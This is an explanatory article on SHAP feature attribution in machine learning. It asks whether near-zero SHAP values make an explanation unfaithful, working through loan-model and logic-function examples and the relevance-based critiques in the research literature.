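# Do small SHAP values show that an explanation misrepresents the model?

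## SHAP values and the argument from small size

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its part in the output, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to a credit score. People use it because many models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to read directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most popular methods of this kind.

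A SHAP value is the share of one prediction that the method credits to one feature. A positive value means that the feature pushed the output up from the model's average, and a negative value means that it pushed the output down. Many explanations contain some values close to zero. One argument is that such an explanation cannot reflect what the model does, because a slight change in the input could turn a small positive value into a small negative one, so that a feature that counted for the prediction would now count against it. Whether this is right depends on what SHAP values measure and on what kind of failure a change of sign would be.

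### The Shapley formula

The method comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among members who had contributed unequally. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the rule to machine learning in 2010. The features become the players, and the prediction becomes the sum to divide. The value for feature *i* is

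$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is a coalition, a set of features held at their values in the input being explained. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves out feature *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* are held at those values and the remaining features take values from the background data, a collection of reference examples. The square bracket is therefore the change in average output when feature *i* joins the coalition.

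The fraction is a weight. Suppose someone reveals the features one at a time in random order. The fraction is the proportion of the |*F*|! possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is thus the average change that a feature makes when it is revealed, over all orders. The averaging matters when the model contains an interaction, meaning that one feature's effect on the output depends on another feature's value. The textbook chapter gives the example of a model that predicts an eight-year-old boy's chance of surviving the *Titanic* from his age, fare, cabin class and other features. The contributions of fare and class change sign depending on which features come before them.

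With no features known, *v* is the model's average output over the background data, called the base value. With all features known, *v* is the prediction. Revealing the features one by one, in any order, moves *v* from the base value to the prediction, so the SHAP values always sum to the prediction minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing the prediction among the features satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that any feature absent from the input be assigned zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, the value assigned to it does not fall. These conditions apply to one input at a time and do not limit how much the values can differ between neighbouring inputs,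 so the theorem does not guarantee that SHAP values are stable.

It also leaves open how to fill in the absent features. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well the applicant lifts. In their data, every good lifter is male. One convention fills in an absent feature using only the background examples that match the known features. Knowing that an applicant lifts well then reveals that he is a man, so for a man who lifts well, lifting receives a value of 0.05, the same as sex, although the model ignores lifting. If the calculation instead draws the absent feature from all the background examples, lifting receives zero and sex receives 0.10. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use this second version in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real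 World*. They call it interventional, and the standard Python package for SHAP implements it.

An explainer is the procedure that computes or estimates the values, and explainers differ mainly in how they handle the number of coalitions. A model with two features has four coalitions, but one with thirty has more than a billion. Exact explainers evaluate them all, which is practical only for a handful of features. Tree-based explainers such as TreeSHAP use the branching structure of decision trees to avoid the enumeration, which makes them fast but limits them to tree models. Sampling explainers accept any model and evaluate only some of the coalitions. One kind draws random feature orders and averages the changes in the model's output; the software in the textbook chapter draws 25 orders by default. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's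 outputs on coalitions, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the SHAP values. Merrick and Taly found that methods which fill in absent features differently give significantly different values for the same input, even when the values are computed exactly.

### A loan score with one small value

Take a lender's model with two features:

f = 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.6 × late payments − 1

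The score is in log-odds of repayment, so zero means even odds and each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Income averages 50 in the background data and late payments average 1. The two features are independent, so both conventions for filling in absent features give the same answer. An applicant has an income of 51 and three late payments. There are four coalitions to evaluate:

| Features known | Income | Late payments | Average output |
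|---|---|---|---|
| None | average 50 | average 1 | 0.90 |
| Income | 51 | average 1 | 0.95 |
| Late payments | average 50 | 3 | −0.30 |
| Both | 51 | 3 | −0.25 |

The base value is 0.9 and the prediction is −0.25, which correspond to a 71% and a 44% chance of repayment. The two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Income raises the average output from 0.90 to 0.95 when it comes first and from −0.30 to −0.25 when it comes second. Both changes are 0.05, so the SHAP value of income is +0.05. Late payments lower the output by 1.2 in either order, so their SHAP value is −1.2. The two values sum to −1.15, which is the prediction minus the base value.

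The order makes no difference here because the model has no interactions. For a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its average: 0.05 × (51 − 50) for income and −0.6 × (3 − 1) for late payments. Lundberg and Lee also state this formula, but they give the model's constant term as the base value, which is correct only when every feature averages zero. In the loan model, the constant is −1 and the base value is 0.9.

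### The argument in steps

Income's +0.05 is the kind of value that the argument has in view. Laid out in full, the reasoning goes:

1. A small SHAP value lies near zero.
2. A small change in the input can carry it across zero.
3. Its meaning then reverses, and a feature that counted for the prediction counts against it.
4. An explanation that reverses so easily does not reflect what the model does.

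Step 1 is true by definition, since magnitude is the absolute size of a SHAP value in the units of the model's output. Whether that size is small depends on the range of the output, because 0.05 is slight in a log-odds score but considerable in a model whose outputs all lie between 0 and 0.1. Step 2 is true of some small values but not others. If a model ignores a feature, that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every input, so changing the input cannot change the value. Step 3 is right about the sign if "for" and "against" mean above and below the base value.

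The problem is in step 4, which conflates two claims. If a SHAP value changes sign after a slight change in the input, the explanation is at most fragile. Saying that the explanation does not reflect the model means calling it unfaithful, which is a different and more serious criticism. The inference from "fragile" to "unfaithful" needs the most support, and steps 1 to 3 provide none.

### What "small" can refer to

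The loan applicant has one small value beside a large one, which is common. In the explanation for the boy on the *Titanic*, his age has a value of 0.2525, while travelling without siblings or a spouse has 0.0027 and his port of embarkation has −0.0032. If a small value were enough on its own to discredit an explanation, most explanations would be discredited. Changing the sign of one of these tiny values also wouldn't change the main account, that his youth raised his predicted chance of survival.

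A low-magnitude explanation has only small SHAP values. For example, an applicant with an income of 51 and one late payment would get values of +0.05 and 0, for a prediction of 0.95 against a base value of 0.9. With only a few features, such an explanation shows that the prediction is close to the average, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the two. It is therefore informative, even though the argument from small size looks stronger when no value is large. With many features, the prediction can be far from the average, since two hundred values of 0.01 add up to 2. A prediction close to the average also doesn't imply that the SHAP values are small. An applicant with an income of 74 and three late payments scores exactly 0.9, with SHAP values of +1.2 and −1.2.

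Analysts also average SHAP values over many predictions to rank features by their general importance. A feature can have a small average even if some of its individual values are large. In the loan model, the plain average of income's values over the background data is zero, because the positive and negative distances from the mean cancel. Averaging the magnitudes avoids the cancellation, but a feature with a value of 2 for one applicant in a hundred and zero for everyone else still averages only 0.02. The argument from small size hardly applies to these averages, because it concerns what happens when one input changes slightly, and an average over thousands of predictions has no single input to change.

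### Sampling error, instability and unfaithfulness

The word "unreliable" can cover three different faults in an explanation, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling error is the gap between an estimated SHAP value and the exact one, and it arises even when the model and the input stay fixed. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, attribute the randomness to the selection of background examples and to the shortcuts used to avoid evaluating every coalition. For the loan applicant, a batch of background examples with an average income of 52 would change income's value from +0.05 to −0.05. Sampling error can also change which features rank highest. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a loan case in which SHAP was run twice on the same trained model and the same input, and savings, checking account status and credit history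 replaced the factors that had dominated the first run. More computation reduces this error, and Merrick and Taly provide confidence intervals for it.

Instability concerns how SHAP values differ between inputs. Günther and colleagues call SHAP values locally stable if each one stays within a set tolerance of its original value throughout a region around the input. Exact values can be unstable. For a heart-disease model, they compared one patient with the 50 nearest neighbours in the data and found that even patients of the same or nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. If those values were exact, extra sampling would not have removed the spread. The spread does show, as they conclude, that a single SHAP value is not representative of how the model treats similar patients.

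An explanation is unfaithful when it disagrees with the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers usually test whether the explanation agrees with what the model does when its inputs change. Tang and colleagues, for example, restore features in order of the size of their attributions, largest first, and add up the squared gaps between the resulting outputs and the full prediction. For the loan applicant, restoring late payments first gives a total of 0.0025, while restoring income first gives 1.44, so the test favours the ranking that the SHAP values imply. Because the test ranks features by magnitude alone, its result would be the same if income's SHAP value were −0.05.

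### From fragile to unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg state the premise that step 4 needs, but in a general form that doesn't concern small values. They set out the assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness, one of which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. From this they derive the corollary that a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations for similar inputs and outputs. They present it as something that other researchers' tests take for granted, and they leave the debate over its merits to later work. They also object to how researchers use such assumptions. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather have measures of how faithful a method is, for which models and in which regions of the input space.

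Even someone who accepts the corollary has to decide when two explanations are different. When the loan applicant's income drops from 51 to 49, the SHAP value for income goes from +0.05 to −0.05, and the prediction barely changes. The two values have opposite signs but are only 0.1 apart, so the explanations would count as stable under Günther and colleagues' definition with a tolerance of 0.1. The argument from small size depends on comparing explanations by sign, but it includes no reason to prefer that to comparing them by distance.

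In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute the corollary. They point out that when an attribution changes between two similar inputs, the model's reasoning may have changed too, and a faithful method should then reflect that change. They discuss experiments on language models in which other researchers replaced, on average, fewer than 10% of the words in a text. The predicted label stayed the same, but the rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell by over 20%. Those researchers concluded that the attribution methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since a model with two possible labels would give the same label half the time by chance.

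The sum rule makes this objection stronger for SHAP. If no SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance, the prediction cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. Günther and colleagues conclude that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is. If the output jumps between two neighbouring inputs, at least one SHAP value must jump too, and an explanation that did not change would misrepresent the model.

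This affects how to interpret measurements of fragility. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, measure how far SHAP values shift between an input and its nearest counterfactuals, which are similar inputs that receive a different decision from the model. Since the model's output differs between them, some SHAP values must differ too. One model they test is a logistic regression with its output in log-odds. This is a linear score like the lender's, so the shift in a feature's SHAP value is the feature's weight times the change in the feature.

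An explanation can also be unfaithful without being fragile. Günther and colleagues show another heart-disease patient whose neighbours have SHAP values for age that rise steadily with age. A reader of the plot would expect the patient's predicted risk to rise with age too. But when they varied the patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age rose, because the SHAP values of other features can also change with age and the plot leaves them out. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) scores explanation methods separately for faithfulness and for robustness, its term for stability, and offers a method with a setting that trades one against the other. On some of its test functions, SHAP did worse than the alternatives on both scores, so fragility and unfaithfulness can occur together. That isn't enough to support Step 4, which infers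 one from the other.

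## Small values that report the model correctly

An exact SHAP value can be close to zero for at least six reasons that don't involve a fault in the explanation. Some come from the model or the input, and others from the output's units or the way an analyst averages the values.

### Features that the model does not use

Suppose the lender also records each applicant's shoe size, and the model gives it a weight of zero. Revealing the shoe size never changes the average output, so its SHAP value is zero. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this property the dummy axiom, under which a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

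For features, the guarantee holds only in the interventional version. The conditional version, which fills in absent features from matching examples only, can credit an unused feature, as it did with lifting in the moving company's hiring model. Kumar and colleagues explain that such indirect credit can expose proxies, as when a lender's model relies on neighbourhood in place of race. But an analyst who wants to identify unused features by their near-zero values needs the interventional version.

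"Unused" also has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish a feature that never affects the output from one that has no effect in a region around the input, and from one where only the slope at the input is zero. Only the first is sure to have a SHAP value of zero. If a model outputs 1 for incomes above 30 and 0 for the rest, and 80% of the background incomes are above 30, then income has a SHAP value of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 for an applicant with an income of 51, even though small changes in that income don't affect the output. A SHAP value of zero also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, since the feature's contributions to different coalitions can cancel.

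### Average inputs

In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value for a person is the feature's weight times the difference between that person's value and the average. An influential feature therefore scores near zero for a person who is average on it. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for linear models with several outputs in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*.

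In the loan model, an applicant with an income of exactly 50 has a SHAP value of zero for income. Income still matters to that applicant's score, because a rise to 70 would add 1.0.

No applicant's value for a yes-or-no feature equals the average, but when one answer is much more common, it is close to the average. Suppose 1% of applicants have been bankrupt and bankruptcy has the largest weight in the model, −3. An applicant without a bankruptcy gets a SHAP value of −3 × (0 − 0.01) = +0.03, and one with a bankruptcy gets −2.97. The value is therefore tiny for 99% of applicants, despite the feature's large weight.

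In a curved model, the SHAP value is small where the output is close to its average, which may not be where the input is close to its average. Kumar and colleagues use the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average output is 0. At the average input, x = 0, the output and the SHAP value are both 1. The SHAP value is zero at x ≈ −0.41, although the output is rising there by about 2.8 per unit of x.

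*VARSHAP* (2025) argues that SHAP captures a model's local behaviour poorly because it measures each feature against the feature's distribution over the whole dataset. That description is accurate, but it doesn't make a small value wrong. A SHAP value of zero for an income of 50 correctly shows that this income didn't move the score from the average, though it is a poor guide to how much another thousand would add.

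The model's slope can sometimes be recovered from SHAP values. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares pairs of individuals and divides each Shapley value by the difference between their feature values. Dividing instead by the distance from the average income of 50 gives 0.05 / 1 for an income of 51 and 1.2 / 24 for an income of 74. Both equal 0.05, the model's weight on income. For an income of exactly 50, the calculation is zero divided by zero, so it can't recover the slope.

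### Average predictions

Kumar and colleagues describe a set of SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the base value. If the prediction is close to the base value, there is little difference to explain, and the values must sum to nearly zero.

A model that looks for rare events usually produces small SHAP values that report it correctly. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) uses a record of nearly three million readings from a rooftop solar plant, of which 97.17% are free of faults. A perfect detector that outputs 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise would have a base value of 0.028 over that record. The features' SHAP values would sum to −0.028 for a fault-free reading and +0.972 for a fault. Unless large positive and negative values cancelled out,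 97% of the explanations would contain only small values.

The imaginary detector also illustrates Kumar and colleagues' criticism of the base value. The explanation compares each prediction with 0.028, an output that no reading gets. That comparison may not help a reader, but the small sum is still the correct difference between the prediction and the base value.

### Credit divided among many features

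If a patch of 100 pixels raises an image classifier's score by 1.0 and the pixels contribute equally, each gets 0.01. The patch matters as much as a single feature with a value of 1.0, though no single pixel does. Analysts sometimes make this division themselves. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) computes SHAP values for segments of a time series, then divides each segment's value equally among its time points. A segment worth 0.5 then gives 0.05 to each of 10 points or 0.01 to each of 50. This adjustment for segment length improved the explanations' scores on most datasets, but made practically no difference when the segments were of equal length.

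Interactions also spread credit, because the Shapley rule divides the credit for an interaction equally among the features in it, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so the whole prediction comes from the interaction of all the features. With inputs of 10, 0.1 and 1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third of the credit, regardless of its value. With 100 features, each would get a hundredth of the prediction.

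Near-copies of a feature can also share its credit. Suppose the lender has the same income figure from a tax return and from a bank statement. One trained model might have a weight of 0.05 on the tax return figure and 0 on the bank statement figure, while another might have 0.025 on each. For an applicant with an income of 74, the interventional SHAP values are +1.2 and 0 in the first model and +0.6 each in the second, but the predictions are identical.

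In the conditional version, exact copies always get equal values, and adding a copy can change the values of other features. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas. Suppose two features, A and B, raise the output by 1.2 only when both are known. Each gets 0.6. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, then A gets 0.8 while B and C get 0.2 each, because A is always needed but either B or C is enough to go with it. B's value falls by two thirds although the model's predictions are the same.

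The solar data contain a real pair of this kind. One feature is the voltage on the panel side, and another is the grid voltage minus the panel voltage. The grid voltage stays near 233 volts, so the two features carry essentially the same information. Across the seven classifiers that Ombiro and Shibwabo compare, the panel voltage averages 23% of the attribution and the difference averages 8%. One classifier ranks the difference first and the panel voltage third. Treating the difference as minor because of its 8% would therefore discount part of the most important signal.

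### The scale of the output

Many classifiers can report either log-odds or a probability, and SHAP values are in whichever unit the analyst chooses to explain. Log-odds of −6 correspond to a probability of about 0.0025, and log-odds of −5 to about 0.0067. If one feature alone makes that difference, its contribution is 1.0 on the log-odds scale and 0.004 on the probability scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that changes in log-odds do not translate uniformly into probability. The same step of 1.0 in the middle of the range, from −0.5 to 0.5, raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62, an increase 58 times as large.

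Both numbers describe the model correctly. The feature multiplies the odds by 2.7 and leaves the risk below 1%. The increase in risk may be negligible for one person, but among a million such people it means about 4,200 more expected cases.

The base value also depends on the scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds, and gives the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.5 and 0.982, average 0.741, which is equivalent to log-odds of 1.05. A prediction with log-odds of 1.05 would therefore have SHAP values that sum to zero on the probability scale and to −0.95 on the log-odds scale. For the same reason, a change of scale can reverse the sign of a SHAP value.

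*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescales one model's log-odds explanations into probabilities and finds that the ranking of important features changes. A feature that mostly affects predictions for people whose probability is near 0 or 1 loses more importance in the conversion than one that mostly affects predictions for people in the middle.

### Averages that cancel

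A small average can come from large values with opposite signs. In *Digital Monitoring of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Users Through Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, Mercadal-Orfila, Serrano and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether people taking HIV-prevention medicine would respond to follow-up questionnaires. Regular physical activity was among the most influential features, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.039. Its signed mean was only −0.0075, because 48.4% of its contributions were positive. These three figures imply that the positive contributions averaged about +0.033 and the negative ones about −0.045.

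A feature whose contributions are smaller but more consistent in sign can also have a signed mean near zero. Being single had a signed mean of +0.0035, similar in size to the −0.0037 for an occasionally balanced diet. But its mean absolute value was 0.017, compared with 0.047 for diet, and 73% of its contributions were positive. For this reason, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports each signed mean with the fraction of examples that share the majority sign.

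Some cancellation is unavoidable in any model. The average prediction over the background data equals the base value, so the mean signed SHAP values of all the features must sum to zero over that data.

Mercadal-Orfila and colleagues warn against reading their small SHAP values as a sign that people's responses are random or unpredictable. Their better evidence is that the model ranks an answered questionnaire above an unanswered one about 82% of the time.

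### Why no cut-off carries over

No fixed number can therefore define a small SHAP value. A value of 0.05 means five cents if a model predicts house prices in dollars, but 50,000 dollars if the same model predicts them in millions of dollars. A cut-off of 0.05 on the probability scale would discard every feature in the perfect fault detector's explanation of a typical fault-free reading. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference data and the treatment of absent features. A threshold that suits one set of choices cannot be assumed to suit another.

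People use thresholds anyway, especially to decide which features to keep in a model. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, observe that most such methods rank features by mean absolute SHAP value and apply a user-chosen cut-off, generally without statistical guarantees. They also show that the size of a feature's value is the wrong test of whether the feature is redundant. In their example, the first feature influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. The first two add nothing once the third is known, but Shapley values that divide up the reduction in prediction error still give them 39% of the credit.

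### Ways of scaling the values

Analysts usually rescale SHAP values before comparing models. Every rescaling discards some information, as the two loan applicants with an income of 51 show. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.17 for the model's scores, which follows if the standard deviation is 20 for income and 1 for late payments. Each cell gives the value for income, then the value for late payments.

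| Scaling | One late payment | Three late payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05, 0 | +0.05, −1.20 |
| Divided by the sum of absolute values | +100%, 0% | +4%, −96% |
| Divided by the spread of predictions | +0.04, 0 | +0.04, −1.03 |
| Standardised within the explanation | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

*Outraged AI* (2025) divides each SHAP value by the sum of the absolute values in the same prediction, to compare classifiers that learned from different groups. The result lies between −1 and 1 and no longer depends on the units, but it also loses the overall size of the explanation. For the applicant with one late payment, income's 0.05 becomes 100%, although the prediction is almost exactly average.

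*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) also divides by total absolute attribution, and describes this as removing arbitrary scale differences between models. It does so when one model's output is a fixed multiple of another's, as with dollars and thousands of dollars, but not when one output is in log-odds and the other in probabilities. Dividing all of a model's average values by one total leaves their order unchanged, so it can't reconcile two scales that rank the features differently. Ombiro and Shibwabo have two classifiers in log-odds and five in probabilities. For now they compare shares of each model's total, and they plan to recompute the values on a common scale.

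A feature's share of the credit also doesn't measure how much it adds to the model's accuracy. In the solar study, a random forest that used only the panel voltage scored 0.72, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while one that used all 29 features scored 0.53.

Dividing SHAP values by the spread of predictions preserves the difference between an average prediction and an unusual one, so it is the better way to judge whether an explanation is low-magnitude. But it ignores whether the spread itself matters. If a model's probabilities all lie close to 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a SHAP value of 0.005 counts as a full standard deviation, even if it could never change a decision. The spread also depends on who is in the data, so a few extreme cases can make everyone else's values look small.

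Other scalings serve narrower purposes. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) subtracts each explanation's mean and divides by its standard deviation to help select the features that suffice for a classification. This preserves the ranking within an image but moves the zero point. In the loan model, it makes the two applicants indistinguishable and turns a late-payments value of zero into −1. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) divides each feature's values by a measure of their overall size to find features that act together. A feature with a hundredth of the influence would then look just as influential as the others.

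Another approach is to measure the SHAP values of an irrelevant feature. *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains the model, and computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value on held-out examples. It repeats this with new random numbers and new data splits. A feature's p-value is the fraction of runs in which it scored below the random column's average, and the default is to keep features with a p-value under 0.01. BorutaShap, as *LLpowershap* (2024) describes it, instead shuffles a copy of every feature and requires the real features to score higher than the best shuffled copy.

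The random column defines "small" relative to the model and its units. This is needed because a trained model can pick up accidental patterns in noise, so an irrelevant feature's average may not be zero. But the p-values are less strict than they appear, because Verhaeghe and colleagues chose a simplified formula that needs fewer runs and allows a fixed cut-off. They acknowledge that the correct formula adds one to both the count and the number of runs. With ten runs, the lowest p-value it can give is 1/11, or about 0.09, and getting below 0.01 would take at least 100 runs.

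The comparison also uses averages over many people and many retrained models, which limits what we can conclude from it about one explanation. If the random column averages 0.03, the test rejects a feature that averages 0.02, even if that average comes from a value of 2 for one applicant in a hundred.

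## Near-zero values for features that change the prediction

An exact SHAP value can also be zero for a feature that affects the prediction. This happens when adding the feature raises the average output for some coalitions and lowers it for others, and the effects cancel. This cancellation is the strongest reason to treat small values as a warning, because more sampling would not remove it.

### Two features that cancel

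Take a model with two features, A and B. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The model's outputs are:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The input to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, so the prediction is 1. The base value, which is the average of the four outputs, is also 1. If only A or only B is known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is 0.5.

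Adding A first therefore lowers the average output from 1 to 0.5, and adding A second raises it from 0.5 to 1. The two orders have equal weight, so A's SHAP value is (−0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0. B's is zero for the same reason. Yet changing either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Both zeros are correct averages, and they sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value. But each one averages two opposite contributions. For A, inputs with A = 1 have a lower average output than inputs in general, while among inputs with B = 1, those with A = 1 have a higher output. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that a SHAP value averages. In this example, it corresponds to the +0.5 from adding A after B, which is half the actual change of 1 because A already equals 1 in half of the background data.

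Comparing explanations before and after the change doesn't reveal the problem. At A = 0 and B = 1, the SHAP values are 0 for A and −1 for B. Changing A lowered the output by 1, but A's SHAP value stayed at zero and B's fell by 1. A's SHAP value did not change sign, so looking for the reversal described in the argument from small size would not reveal the problem either.

Cancellation can also occur when a SHAP value isn't small. Suppose the model also adds 2 to the output whenever A = 1. At the original input, A's contributions become +0.5 and +1.5, and its SHAP value becomes +1. The contributions still differ by 1 depending on whether B is known, but a reader couldn't tell this from the size of the SHAP value.

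### Relevant features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare SHAP values with a logical definition of which features matter to a prediction. They call a set of features an abductive explanation if holding those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, and removing any one of them would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the two-feature example, neither feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so the only abductive explanation contains both. Both features are therefore relevant, even though their SHAP values are zero.

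One of their own examples is a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs B when A = 1 and C when A = 0. When all three features equal 1, the output is 1. Fixing A and B at 1 guarantees that output, as does fixing B and C at 1, so all three features are relevant. But A's SHAP value is zero, because learning that A = 1 raises the average output by 0.25 if only B is known, lowers it by 0.25 if only C is known, and doesn't change it if neither or both are known. The SHAP values of B and C are 0.375 and 0.125.

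In the same model, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero SHAP value. When A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, the output is 0, and the values of A and B are enough to guarantee it. C still has a SHAP value of 0.125, because the Shapley formula includes coalitions in which A is unknown, and C affects the output whenever A = 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, combine the two faults in one decision tree. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 0, unless they study arts, in which case it predicts 4 for those from non-urban households and 7 for those from urban ones. The authors explain the prediction of 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Her honours status guarantees that prediction, and without it the prediction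 would be 0. Her SHAP values are:

| Feature | SHAP value | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | Yes |
| Urban household | +0.08 | No |
| Studies science | −0.50 | No |

The value is again zero because two opposite effects cancel exactly when weighted over all the orders. The average prediction over all combinations of features is about 1.42, because the arts students who aren't in the honours programme raise it. Being an honours student therefore lowers the average to 1, but among science students it raises the prediction from 0 to 1.

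If the tree predicted 2 and 3 for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, the SHAP value of honours status would be +0.28. The change affects neither honours students nor science students, but it changes the explanation for someone who is both.

### How often this happens

To measure how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. In 11.9% of them, a relevant feature scored exactly zero for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 4%, an irrelevant feature also had a non-zero score for the same input. None of the functions showed the complete reversal in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a non-zero score.

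The 11.9% is a share of functions, not explanations. The paper reports 43,008 zero scores for relevant features across about 1.05 million inputs, so at most about 4% of the inputs had one. Most of these functions also bear little resemblance to models a company would train. In the paper's models built from six datasets, no relevant feature scored exactly zero, but irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

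These counts could understate the problem because they include only exact zeros. If the first output in the two-feature example were 2.9 instead of 3, each SHAP value would be 0.0125. A reader would probably dismiss a feature with a value that small, but the counts would not include it. The results from the six datasets don't show how many relevant features had negligible scores.

The counts could also overstate the problem, because a feature can be relevant even if changing it alone has no effect. In the three-feature example, changing A from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1 because C is also 1, so A matters there only in combination with C.

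Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that functions with these faults exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the fault. Larger models can therefore have them too, but the proof doesn't show how often they occur in the models that people use. Someone who builds a model can also deliberately produce a low SHAP value for a sensitive feature, and none of these counts cover such cases.

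### Regression and smooth models

One could object that these examples treat class labels as numbers or depend on sudden jumps between outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer this objection with models whose outputs are real numbers. In the simplest one, the output is 1 whenever A = 1. When A = 0, the output is 1 − 6α if B = 0 and 1 + 2α if B = 1, for any nonzero α. At A = 1 and B = 1, A contributes +α when it is added before B and −α when it is added after B. These average to a SHAP value of zero for A, while B's is α, even though A = 1 alone guarantees the output.

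They then construct continuous models with the same SHAP values, including ones that are Lipschitz-continuous. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if there is an upper limit, called its Lipschitz constant, on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Researchers use this limit to make models robust, so that a small change in the input cannot change the output much. The authors also argue that the same faults occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

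The two-feature example is easier to make smooth. The formula 3 − 3A − 3B + 4AB gives the four outputs in the table and also works for values between 0 and 1. With the same background data, both SHAP values are still zero at A = B = 1, but lowering A to 0.9 while B stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.9.

This cancellation can occur however low the model's Lipschitz constant is. Dividing every output by 1,000 also divides the constant by 1,000, but the zero SHAP values remain zero. A low constant does limit how large an effect a feature with a zero SHAP value can have, because it limits how much a given change in any feature can change the output.

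### Whether relevance is the right test

The main reply to these results is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whereas its SHAP value is its average contribution. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines SHAP scores as misleading when the features that score zero are not exactly the irrelevant ones. By that definition, a correctly calculated average contribution can be misleading simply because it doesn't measure relevance.

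The critics respond that people have long described SHAP values as measures of influence. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an earlier statement by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. That statement follows from the dummy axiom, but it does not imply that every feature with a contribution of zero lacks influence.

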